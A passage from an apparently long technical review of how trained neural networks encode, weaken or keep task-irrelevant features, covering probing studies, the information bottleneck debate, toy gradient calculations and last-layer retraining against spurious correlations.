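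The ignored features also differed. Any pixel of a coloured shape shows its colour, so further processing does little to help a probe decode it. To locate a chair against a photograph of a forest, a network must separate the chair from the trees, and the layers that help it recognise the chair may do much of this separation. Hermann and Lampinen put their shapes at random positions but probed only for shape, texture and colour, so their results don't show whether position became easier or harder to decode. Their network also needed far less knowledge of objects to distinguish seven shapes than a network needs to sort photographs into natural categories.

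Later stages of vision can still encode position, even though researchers often call them "invariant" to it. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* found that invariance to position and category increased along the macaque pathway together with factorisation, which means that two properties change the activity along perpendicular directions. Position can then account for less of the total variance and still be easy to decode, because changes in category no longer interfere with it.

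Convolutional networks may not develop the same invariance as brains. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* describes a comparison between the human brain and 14 convolutional networks. Object representations that tolerate changes such as a new viewing condition grew stronger from lower to higher areas of the brain, but weaker from lower to higher layers of the networks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network trained on categories steadily discards all other information.

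### When an ignored feature becomes easier to decode

*Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports a more direct test, with an untrained baseline and features that are hard to read from pixels. Xie, Huang and colleagues used a 3D graphics engine to make 1.3 million images of 548 object models in 117 categories, each at a random position and angle in a random scene. They trained separate networks to estimate an object's distance from the camera, its horizontal and vertical position, its rotation, or its category. For the layer-by-layer analysis, they used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and trained linear probes on its responses to 2,000 held-out images.

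Networks trained on distance, position or rotation usually encoded category much better than untrained networks did, although their training included no category labels. A probe could read category from their early and middle layers about as well as from those of networks trained on category, and a difference appeared only in the late layers. By Hermann and Lampinen's own standard, then, training can enhance a feature that the labels do not include.

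Category may have been somewhat relevant to some of these tasks. The engine defines an object's rotation relative to a standard orientation of that object, so a network has to recognise something about the object to estimate its rotation. The horizontal and vertical position of an object's centre has no such obvious link to its category, but Xie and colleagues also found the enhancement in networks trained on position.

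They also tested what happens when the ignored feature never varies in training. One group of networks saw objects from a single category, and another saw the same number of images but from all 117 categories. Variation in category improved the decoding of category in the middle layers of networks trained on distance, position and rotation. If variation forced a network to become insensitive to category, the second group should have encoded it less well.

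The one exception looks much more like suppression. Xie and colleagues trained networks to categorise objects that were either always in the centre of the image or at varying positions. Varying the position made it easier to decode from the middle layers but harder to decode from the last two. Position varied in this training, unlike the useless properties in Ravichander and colleagues' training sets, and the networks became less sensitive to it in the final layers, where they had to choose a category.

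Xie and colleagues saw a similar split between late layers and the rest when they compared larger ResNet-50 networks with primate data. They used two scores, and higher is better for both. The brain score measures how well a network predicts recordings from four visual areas, using whichever layer works best for each area. The behaviour score uses only the second-to-last layer and measures how well its readout matches the way primates categorise objects.

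| Training task | Brain score | Behaviour score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained) | 0.238 | 0.020 |
| Distance | 0.399 | 0.107 |
| Horizontal and vertical position | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 0.403 | 0.171 |
| Category | 0.412 | 0.440 |

A network trained to output only distance came within 4% of the category-trained network's brain score but reached only about a quarter of its behaviour score. Xie and colleagues warn that the behaviour score favours networks trained on categories because it comes from categorisation tasks. The score is therefore a poor overall measure of how brain-like a network is, but it is still useful for showing how little category information a spatially trained network makes available just before its output.

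### What later work confirms

Xie and colleagues also measured the similarity between networks trained on different tasks. In the early and middle layers, these networks often differed no more than networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. They diverged clearly only in the late layers. This need not contradict Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a trained network is closer to an untrained one than to one trained on another task, because Hermann and Lampinen compared only upper layers, where Xie and colleagues also found divergence.

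The two groups also measured similarity differently, but this probably matters less. Xie and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same images. When Hermann and Lampinen used it on small networks trained on binary strings, they got much the same pattern as with their own measure.

The amount of training may matter more. Each ResNet-18 in the later study processed 32 million images, counting repeats, compared with about 309,000 for each network in the 2020 Trifeature experiments. A network trained on a few thousand distinct pictures with seven labels may find a narrow solution that damages other features before it has learned much about objects in general. The difficulty of decoding a feature before training probably matters too. An untrained network encodes colour almost perfectly but object category poorly, so the encoding of category has far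 more room to improve. Difficulty can't be the only factor, because texture was the hardest Trifeature feature to decode before training, and its decodability still fell when it was ignored. Training the 2020 networks on a hundred times as many images would help separate the two explanations.

The evidence is strongest near the output, where networks in both studies encoded the feature they were trained on much better than the features they ignored. There is weaker evidence that training makes networks encode ignored features less well than untrained networks do. Hermann and Lampinen found this effect with simple images, but Xie and colleagues mostly did not find it with object categories.

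*SynCo* (2026) reuses the Trifeature images, training on pairs of them with 800 of the 1,000 combinations in the training set and 200 held out. It tests how a model combines information from two inputs, so it doesn't repeat the original comparison between trained and untrained networks.

Evidence from newer architectures is less direct. *IRIS* (2026) gave vision transformers images of parallel stripes (gratings) and used linear regression to predict the stripes' angle from the average hidden state of the image patches. The regression explained more than 95% of the variation in angle in every model and at every layer tested, even at layers where angle no longer had much effect on which images had similar hidden states. *IRIS* suggests that similarity at those layers depended instead on features more relevant to the task.

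If so, the angle was encoded much less strongly but could be decoded almost as well as before, and a probe alone would have missed the change. But without an untrained transformer's score to compare with the 95%, we can't tell whether training strengthened or weakened the encoding of angle. Gratings are also much simpler than photographs, and a probe may have more trouble recovering the angle of a chair in a crowded room.

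## Why irrelevant information survives training

Training weakened the encoding of ignored features in Hermann and Lampinen's image networks but did not erase it, and in most of Xie and colleagues' networks it did not weaken that encoding. A network small enough to solve by hand shows why training can leave so much irrelevant information in place.

### Training changes only what reaches the output

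The network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has to output x₁. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so x₂ is an ignored feature that gives no clue to the answer. The hidden state is also a pair of numbers:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are pairs of weights. The first entry of w₂, for example, sets how strongly x₂ affects the first hidden number. The output is a·h with a fixed readout a = (1, 0), so it equals the first hidden number and the second has no effect on it. Half the average squared error is

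L = ½ E[(a·h − x₁)²] = ½(a·w₁ − 1)² + ½(a·w₂)²

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient of the error. For w₂ the gradient is

∂L/∂w₂ = a(a·w₂)

The number in brackets is how much of x₂ leaks into the output. The gradient points along a, so training changes only the first entry of w₂.

Suppose that w₁ is (1, 0) and w₂ starts at (0.5, 0.5), so the output is x₁ + 0.5x₂. Training shrinks the first entry of w₂ as 0.5e⁻ᵗ, where t is the number of steps times the step size, and the second entry stays at 0.5. The hidden state ends up as (x₁, 0.5x₂). The error is then zero, so further training would change nothing. The network doesn't use x₂, but a probe can still recover it perfectly by doubling the second number in the hidden state.

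Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. At a rate of 0.01 for a time of 100, decay reduces the second entry of w₂ from 0.5 to 0.5e⁻¹, or about 0.18. It also shrinks the first entry of w₁, but the error gradient counteracts it there, and the weight settles at about 0.99. The share of the hidden state's variance that x₂ explains falls from 20% to about 3%. A probe can still recover x₂ perfectly by multiplying the second number by 5.4 instead of 2.

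Noise limits this recovery. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to both hidden numbers, the best linear probe recovers the following shares of the variance of x₁ and x₂ (R²):

| Stage | w₂ | R² for x₁ | R² for x₂ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Trained on the task | (0, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Trained with weight decay | (0, 0.18) | 0.80 | 0.12 |

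Training on the task makes x₁ easier to decode because x₂ no longer interferes with it in the first hidden number. Training also makes x₂ slightly harder to decode, but most of the suppression of x₂ requires both weight decay and noise. Noise alone doesn't make this network discard anything, because with a fixed readout it adds a constant to the average error and so doesn't change the gradient.

Real networks also train their readout, which can preserve even more of x₂. With a = (1, −1), the x₂ in the two hidden numbers cancels, so the output is exactly x₁ even though w₂ is still (0.5, 0.5). Noise makes this solution worse because the output contains the noise from both hidden numbers, which doubles its noise variance.

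The network is also linear and has a single hidden layer. In a nonlinear network, a hidden state still receives an error signal only through its effect on the output, but the same weights often help encode several features. An update that improves the encoding of shape can therefore damage or improve the encoding of colour by accident. If x₁ and x₂ were correlated, x₂ would also help predict the answer until the network had learned to use x₁, so training could strengthen the encoding of x₂ for a while.

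### The information bottleneck

Nothing in L rewards the network for removing x₂ from the second hidden number. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and others introduced in 1999, adds such a reward. Its objective is to minimise

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where X is the input, T the hidden state and Y the correct output. Mutual information, written I, is the average number of bits that one variable provides about another, and β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth compared with a bit about the input. Encoding an irrelevant colour would increase the first term without increasing the second.

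Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that ordinary training brings networks close to this optimum, even though the error they minimise has no compression term. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. The correct class depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to, so a network could discard at least 6 of the input's 12 bits. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2, and used the tanh function, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

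Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described a short fitting phase of training, in which the layers gained information about the label, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which they lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few random examples at a time. Once the error is small, these estimates are mostly random fluctuations, and the weights drift in a way that, on their account, removes input detail while keeping the answers accurate. They also believed this compression was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting.

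Random sampling can't have this effect in the two-unit network, because the gradient from any single example also points along a and so never moves the second entry of w₂. That network is too simple to refute a theory of deep networks, but Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found similar problems in larger ones in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018). They reproduced the compression phase with tanh, then replaced tanh with the widely used ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input only increased. They saw the same contrast in larger networks trained on images of handwritten digits.

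The difference comes largely from how researchers measure the information. A noiseless network usually gives each of the 4,096 patterns its own hidden state, so the exact information about the input is 12 bits however large the weights become. To get a more informative number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and treated all activations in a bin as identical. The top bin contains every activation above 0.933, which tanh produces for any input above 1.68. If a neuron multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight of 1, about 9% of its activations fall into the two outermost bins, compared with about 87% for a weight of 10. As the weight grows, the measured information falls towards one bit, even though the neuron still gives a different output for every input.

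Saxe and colleagues also trained tanh networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from gradient descent, and found similar compression. They found no clear link between compression and generalisation. Some linear networks generalised well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting.

However, they conceded that networks do compress irrelevant inputs when the task requires it. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 contributed only noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the relevant ones increased. The total didn't fall, so measuring only the total would not have revealed the compression. The compression also happened during fitting, without a separate later phase.

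This result agrees with the two-unit network, in which training removes x₂ from the output as it reduces the error, but it doesn't show that the irrelevant inputs became impossible to decode. Saxe and colleagues had to assume noise in the hidden state to get a finite amount of information. Their measure therefore falls when an encoding becomes weak relative to that assumed noise, even if the network has no noise.

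### Noise and the cost of activity

Noise in a network during training can change what the network learns. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 50 neurons with different amounts of noise and different penalties on activity. Each trial began with one of two colours. Half a second later a square or a diamond appeared, drawn thick or thin, while the colour stayed on. After both disappeared, the network had to report whether the combination of colour and shape was rewarded. The rule was an exclusive or (XOR), so neither colour nor shape predicted reward by itself.

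Width was irrelevant throughout. Colour was necessary for the answer, but the network could ignore it until the shape appeared. Stroud and colleagues minimised the sum of the error in the reward period and a penalty proportional to the squared firing rates over the whole trial. They interpret this penalty as the energy used by firing. They trained ten networks for each combination of five noise levels and five penalty strengths.

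With little noise and a weak penalty, a linear probe could decode both width and early colour well. With strong noise and a weak penalty, it could still decode early colour but not width. With moderate noise and a moderate penalty, it decoded both features poorly, though above chance. The networks performed the task about equally well in all three cases, so the task alone did not determine how strongly they encoded the ignored features. No combination of noise and penalty made width easier to decode than early colour, which the networks would need later in the trial.

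The starting weights mattered too. When Stroud and colleagues began with large random input weights, every feature was almost perfectly decodable before training, and training hardly changed decoding while the stimuli were on. A trained network can therefore encode an irrelevant feature strongly because it did so at the start, like the second entry of w₂.

A simplified linear model helps to separate the effects of noise and cost. Let γ be the distance between the average hidden states for the two values of the relevant feature, α the corresponding strength of the irrelevant feature's encoding, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and c the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions. The accuracy of the best linear readout increases with

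D = (γ² / 2σ²) · (1 − c²α² / (4σ² + α²))

while the metabolic cost contains the term (γ² + α²)/4. If the two directions are perpendicular, c is zero and the strength of the irrelevant feature has no effect on accuracy. Only the metabolic cost then gives the network a reason to reduce α.

When the directions overlap and there is little noise, a network can gain much more from turning an irrelevant feature away from the relevant one than from weakening it. For example, with α = 1, c = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, interference reduces D to 76% of its maximum. Halving the irrelevant feature's strength raises D only to 78%, but halving the overlap raises it to 94%. With more noise (σ = 1), D is already at 95%, and either change raises it to almost 99%.

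As the model predicted, the strength of the irrelevant encoding in the trained networks depended mainly on the penalty, and its overlap with the relevant encoding depended mainly on the noise. Width was therefore probably hard to decode under strong noise and a weak penalty partly because the noise hid its encoding, as it did with x₂, so the poor decoding can't be entirely due to the network removing information.

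The networks suppressed early colour differently because the task required it again later. In these networks, a neuron's firing rate is zero whenever its internal activity is negative. Suppose one colour takes a neuron to −1 and the other takes it to −2. The firing rate is zero for both, so a probe of the firing rates can't distinguish them and the neuron adds nothing to the penalty. If a shape then adds 1.5, the neuron fires at a rate of 0.5 for the first colour and stays at zero for the second. Stroud and colleagues found this mechanism in networks with two neurons. In the larger networks, the proportion of negative colour inputs correlated strongly with poor early decoding of colour. So a feature that can't be decoded from firing rates may still be available to the network.

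Stroud and colleagues compared the networks with recordings of 376 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that watched the same stimuli. As the monkeys learned, early colour and width became harder to decode and the XOR combination became easier. This pattern most resembled the networks with moderate noise and a moderate penalty. The reviews published with the article describe the match as highly qualitative, because activity levels, time scales and decoding accuracies all differ between the monkeys and the networks. One reviewer objected that the data did not support the explanation in terms of metabolic cost. Stroud and colleagues replied that firing rates fell as the monkeys learned, as would be expected if neural activity had a metabolic cost, but accepted that colour decoding could have changed for other reasons. They also accepted another reviewer's suggestion that the suppression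 might occur before the signals reach the prefrontal cortex. The results from the artificial networks do not depend on this comparison, because Stroud and colleagues set the noise and penalty in those networks themselves.

### A distractor that stays but stops interfering

The linear model predicts that reducing the overlap between two features can matter more than weakening the irrelevant one. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this in a model of the flanker task, a standard psychological test of attention. In this version of the task, a player sees a group of birds and reports the direction of the central one while ignoring the flankers around it. People are slower and make more errors when the flankers point in a different direction from the central bird.

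Jaffe and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 75 people who had practised the game extensively. A seven-layer convolutional network processed the image and produced a rate of evidence for each of four directions. A second component accumulated the evidence until one direction reached a threshold, which gave both a choice and a response time. They fitted the whole model to each person's choices and response times, including mistakes.

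A linear probe decoded the target's direction with 27% accuracy from the first layer (chance was 25%) and almost perfectly from the fourth. The flankers' direction also became easier to decode at first. By the third layer, probes decoded both directions with more than 90% accuracy, and the network encoded them along similar axes in its hidden state. In later layers, probes decoded the flankers' direction less accurately but still fairly well, and the network encoded it along axes increasingly perpendicular to the target's.

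Jaffe and colleagues found no relationship between how easily a probe could decode the flankers from a model and how many flanker errors the model made. This is evidence against the idea that the errors occurred because the network had failed to remove the flankers. Models whose target and flanker encodings overlapped more did lose more accuracy when the directions conflicted. But overlap didn't predict how much the flankers slowed responses, so it can explain only part of their influence.

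However, these models learned to reproduce human behaviour. Flankers are irrelevant to the correct answer in the game, but they help predict when a person will make a mistake, so the training objective favoured encoding them. Jaffe and colleagues therefore trained the same networks on the correct answers alone. In the last two convolutional layers, a probe decoded the flankers about as accurately as in the models of human behaviour. But conflicting flankers did not reduce accuracy in the networks trained on correct answers, and the target and flanker encodings in those networks overlapped less.

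Training produced this arrangement in the two-unit network, where x₂ remained in the hidden state but no longer affected the output. The evidence from the flanker models is correlational, however, because Jaffe and colleagues compared models that differed in their overlap. A causal test would be to rotate the flanker encoding inside one network and check whether its errors changed.

### Keeping the input as well as the answer

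A network may also have to encode how uncertain its information is, which is more complex than a direction or a colour. When two noisy senses both indicate where an object is, the best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable one. A Bayesian observer would compute a posterior, a probability for every possible position given both signals. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016), Orhan and Ma argued that ordinary networks learn to encode posteriors even when trained only to produce good estimates.

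In one of their tests, they froze a network trained on two signals and connected its hidden layer to a larger network that received a third. The combined network performed optimally, which suggested that the frozen layer encoded the uncertainty of the first two signals. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) pointed out in *When sufficiency is insufficient* that a layer that just copied its inputs would also pass, because the rest of the network could compute the posterior from the copy.

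Kalburge and Lengyel therefore measured what the hidden layer kept in addition to the posterior. Their networks had a hidden layer of 200 units and received the activity of two groups of 50 simulated neurons, whose overall response strength varied from trial to trial. The networks estimated a single quantity that drove both groups in one task and the sum of two quantities in another. The researchers trained one probe on the hidden layer to recover the posterior and another to reconstruct the activity of all 100 input neurons. For comparison, they built one network that copied its inputs and another that encoded the posterior but discarded the remaining detail.

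The trained networks encoded the posterior fairly well but generally retained about as much input information as the copying network. The study's NeurIPS version, *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations*, likewise concludes that such networks encode posteriors without compressing their inputs as the task would allow. An earlier version, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), looked for the fitting and compression phases of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby but found them in none of the networks. Some networks with small starting weights compressed early in training but soon lost the compressed code as their encoding of the posterior improved.

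The hidden layer had twice as many units as there were inputs, so these networks didn't need to discard anything to save space. Kalburge and Lengyel also trained recurrent networks with only 13 hidden units to track a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements. These networks lost some input information, especially about older measurements, but less than an optimal tracker would. They also encoded the posterior worse than either comparison network, and both results held when the hidden layer had only five units. A small hidden layer therefore doesn't guarantee that a network discards the right information.

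Irrelevant information can also remain in a hidden state without interfering with the answer, if a simple readout can extract the posterior without it. Kalburge and Lengyel call this readout compression, as opposed to deleting the information. They tested for it by comparing how well a linear probe and a more powerful nonlinear probe recovered the posterior. In the task with a single quantity, the linear probe worked well, but it would also have worked on a plain copy of the inputs. In the task with a sum, the gap between the probes was not significantly smaller after training than before. The networks had learned to give accurate estimates without consistently separating the posterior from the rest of the input information.

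Kalburge and Lengyel say that networks might compress more under conditions such as noise, dropout and narrower layers, but they did not vary noise or dropout in these experiments. Their finding is therefore compatible with the suppression that Stroud and colleagues produced with noise and a penalty on activity.

### Why residual connections help information survive

A deep network gives irrelevant information many more chances to disappear, because every layer transforms the hidden state again. An ordinary linear layer replaces its input with

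h′ = Vh

where V is a matrix of weights. If the layer's V does not carry x₂ forward, x₂ is lost. Suppose ten such layers each multiply the second hidden number by 0.8. Its weight on x₂ falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, and with the same noise as before added at the end, the best linear recovery of x₂ falls from an R² of 0.50 to 0.01.

A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output:

h′ = h + Vh

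Now x₂ passes through unchanged when V is zero. To erase it from the second hidden number, a layer has to add the negative of that number, so the corresponding entry of V must be −1. Weight decay pulls V towards zero, so in an ordinary layer it tends to erase a feature that does not affect the error, while in a residual layer it tends to preserve it. A transformer's residual stream preserves information by default for the same reason.

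However, a feature's share of the stream can shrink. If ten layers each add independent activity with a variance of 1 in other directions, x₂'s share of the variance falls from 20% to about 2%, although a probe can still decode it perfectly if there is no noise. Some residual networks also lose information between layers. ResNet-50, one of the two networks Hermann and Lampinen trained, sets negative values to zero with a ReLU after each addition and reduces the image's resolution at several stages.

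## Why equally relevant features are encoded unequally

Weight decay, noise and residual connections affect how much of an ignored feature remains after training. But a network can encode some features far more strongly than others even when all are equally useful for the task. Hermann and Lampinen showed this by changing their coloured shapes so that two features each predicted the same label.

### Two clues to one label

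In the most extreme version, every triangle was red, every trapezoid was orange, and so on, so a network could get every answer right using colour, shape, or both. Hermann and Lampinen trained the probes on other images, in which colour and shape varied independently, so that a probe for shape couldn't succeed by using colour.

After training on 4,900 such images, AlexNet encoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. Although shape predicted every label, training made it harder to decode at the last convolutional stage and the first fully connected layer. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode than texture, which fell below its untrained baseline at the last convolutional stage. Like AlexNet, ResNet-50 encoded colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. Probes also decoded colour best and texture worst from untrained networks.

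A small calculation shows how an early advantage can grow. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and both features always agree with it, but colour reaches the network as 2y and shape only as y. One hidden unit receives colour and another receives shape. The colour unit has the same weight u on its input and its output, and the shape unit has the same weight v on both, so the network's output is (2u² + v²)y. If e = 1 − 2u² − v² is the remaining error, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

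du/dt = 2ue and dv/dt = ve

If both weights start at 0.1, colour contributes 0.02 to the output and shape 0.01. Training stops changing the weights when e reaches zero, and by then colour contributes 0.93 and shape 0.07. Shape is just as reliable, but colour removes most of the error before the weight on shape has grown much. Both weights increase here, so the calculation doesn't explain why shape fell below its untrained baseline in AlexNet. The two features share many weights in AlexNet, so updates that strengthen the encoding of colour may damage that of shape.

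Hermann and Lampinen also let one feature determine the label while a second matched it in 10% to 90% of the images. With ten possible values, 10% meant no correlation. The second feature mostly stayed at or below its untrained baseline, though they had expected it to become easier to decode as the correlation increased. Its decodability was about the same at every correlation except the highest, 90%, where AlexNet encoded it slightly better than an untrained network. A network that can get the label from a fully reliable feature gains little from a correlated one.

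### An easy clue against a more reliable one

Often no feature is fully reliable. To study this case, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 binary digits. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard feature, the XOR of two digits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of the examples, and they varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%. To find out which feature a network used, they tested it on strings in which only one of the two still predicted the label.

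The networks switched to the easy feature before it had become as reliable as the hard one. They already relied on it more when it was right 80% of the time and the hard feature was right 90% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen had drawn the two features' errors independently, so the best rule was to follow the hard feature whenever the two disagreed. However, the training sets had just 256 examples, and the networks might have learned the hard feature better with more data.

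A probe could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it agreed with the label only half the time and so was useless, but it could decode the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it. A nonlinear probe trained on 2,048 examples did little better than a linear one. Yet probes could recover a single digit from either half of the string with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature in that half was useless, so the networks had kept much of the input needed to compute the hard feature. That wouldn't be enough to recover the feature itself, because a probe that decodes each of two digits with 80% accuracy and makes independent errors gets their XOR right only 68% of the time.

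### Features with separate outputs

In these experiments, two features competed to predict one label. Lampinen and colleagues removed the competition by giving every feature its own output and making the features statistically independent. They trained the networks to over 95% accuracy on new inputs for every feature, with a few exceptions among the harder language tasks.

One of these was the small network with an easy feature (the value of a single binary digit) and a hard one (whether the sum of four others was odd). *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the network's last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew especially fast while the network was learning the hard feature. Even the individual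 units that encoded the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one.

Networks learn the easy feature first, which could explain its advantage. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance.

The rest of the gap has to do with how a network computes a hard feature. For example, one network could compute the XOR of two digits by using one unit to detect whether both digits are 1 and another to detect whether at least one is, then subtracting the first from the second. Another network could add the outputs of two units that each detect one of the two combinations that make the XOR equal to 1. If the four possible inputs are equally common, the XOR explains only a third of the variance in either pair of units,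 even though both units exist only to compute it. The other two thirds comes from intermediate results.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore also predicted the hidden states from all 16 possible patterns of the hard feature's four digits, which takes any such intermediate results into account. The easy feature still explained much more variance when the network had learned both features together. When the network had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's patterns explained slightly more variance. A feature can therefore explain little variance either because the network encodes it weakly or because the network spreads its computation over many patterns of activity.

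### Frequency, position and number of values

A feature's frequency, as well as its difficulty, affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks reported all four perfectly, but the rarer feature explained less variance than the common one of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because they receive more updates for them. Part of the difference would arise without this effect, because a yes-or-no feature present in a fraction p of the examples has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. If both moved the hidden state by the same distance, the rare one would still explain only 36% as much variance.

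When a transformer gives several answers in a row, their order affects how strongly it encodes the feature behind each one. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to read 40 letters and answer eight questions about different parts of the sequence, such as whether a part matched a certain string. They randomized the order of the questions in each of 128 datasets. Features that came earlier in the sequence of answers generally explained more of the variance in the hidden state just before each answer. The order had little effect in the encoder, the half of the transformer that reads the letters.

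The number of possible answers also made a large difference. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural.

In some networks the usual order reverses. When Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, networks without residual connections encoded colour most strongly. ResNets encoded shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first and shape last. This may be because residual connections favour features that require information from a large area. Results from the encoders of the transformers, which also have residual connections, partly support this explanation. For strings of nested brackets, for example, the maximum depth of nesting explained the most variance in the encoder, while the type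 of the first bracket explained the most near the output. But adding residual connections to the networks that read binary digits didn't reverse the order.

Irrelevant parts of an input can also change which of the relevant features a network encodes most strongly. The ResNets favoured shape, but colour and texture explained more variance than shape when Lampinen and colleagues added two objects that the network had to ignore and reduced each feature to two possible answers. Reducing the number of answers without adding the objects only weakened the advantage of shape.

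Training methods can have a similar effect. The networks that read binary digits ended up encoding the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one when trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Earlier in training, when their accuracy on the hard feature was already 90–95%, they still encoded the easy feature more strongly. The transformers showed no such reversal with dropout.

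### What similarity scores and principal components miss

Methods that focus on the largest patterns in the hidden states can overlook features that a network needs. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. In one network trained on an easy and a hard feature, keeping only the first two components left answers about the easy feature perfect but reduced answers about the hard feature to chance. The network needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature. For each additional easy feature that Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to report, the hard feature appeared one component later.

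Similarity analysis is also misleading here. A network that reports both features looks very similar to one that reports only the easy feature, and unlike one that reports only the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature aren't particularly similar even to one another, partly because they can compute it in different ways. In the XOR example, both pairs of units give exactly the same answers, but the distances between the four inputs in one pair correlate at −0.79 with those in the other.

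Unequal encoding matters for research that compares networks with brains. Neuroscientists often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, and treat the result as the best score a model could be expected to reach. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue that this ceiling may be too low, because two brains could compute the same feature in incompatible ways. In their example, networks trained on several easy features matched networks trained on several hard ones better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. A model could therefore reach the ceiling without computing the hard features.

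### Whether a neglected feature is missing or only unused

Photographs often contain misleading clues like the ones Hermann and Lampinen built into their images. In Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, 95% of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird against water or a landbird against land. The correct answer depends only on the bird, but the background predicts it well. Researchers call such a clue a spurious feature, and relying on one shortcut learning. To detect shortcut learning, they group the images by bird and background and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst, usually a rare combination such as a waterbird on land.

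Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether image classifiers that rely on the background fail to encode the bird. They trained one ResNet-50 on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the test images' backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network could evidently recognise the birds, but its predictions relied more on the background when one was present.

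If so, replacing only the readout should correct the errors. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer with a new one, which they trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group while keeping the rest of the network frozen. They did the same for three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a clue that two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, the mention of a group such as Muslims or women is a clue to whether a comment is toxic.

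| Dataset | Worst group, old readout | Worst group, new readout | Average, old readout | Average, new readout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average accuracy fell because the spurious features help with most examples. The large gains in the worst groups show that the hidden states contained much more of the relevant information than the old readout used.

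But all these networks had been pretrained on large collections of other images or text, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and was harder to classify. It showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top also matched the label in every training image, the networks relied entirely on the top half and misclassified every image in the worst group of mismatched images. A new readout could still identify the bottom half accurately for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

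When the top half matched the label in 99% of the training images instead of all of them, a new readout worked almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone, for all three pairs. The remaining 1% probably matters because the easy feature can't remove the error on those images, so training continues to strengthen the hard one. In the calculation with colour and shape, by contrast, the error fell to zero and the weight on shape stopped growing.

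Hermann and Lampinen's findings are largely compatible with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, although Kirichenko and colleagues present the two as contrary. The failure with cars and trucks resembles the suppression that Hermann and Lampinen found when two features were perfectly correlated and one was much easier. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that they are not typical of practical problems.

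Retraining the readout has limits in large networks too. When a picture's texture and shape conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs usually classifies it by texture, and by shape in only 21.4% of cases. Training a new readout on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The original network had encoded some shape information that its readout didn't use, but apparently much less than a network can learn to encode.

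### Why a new readout helps

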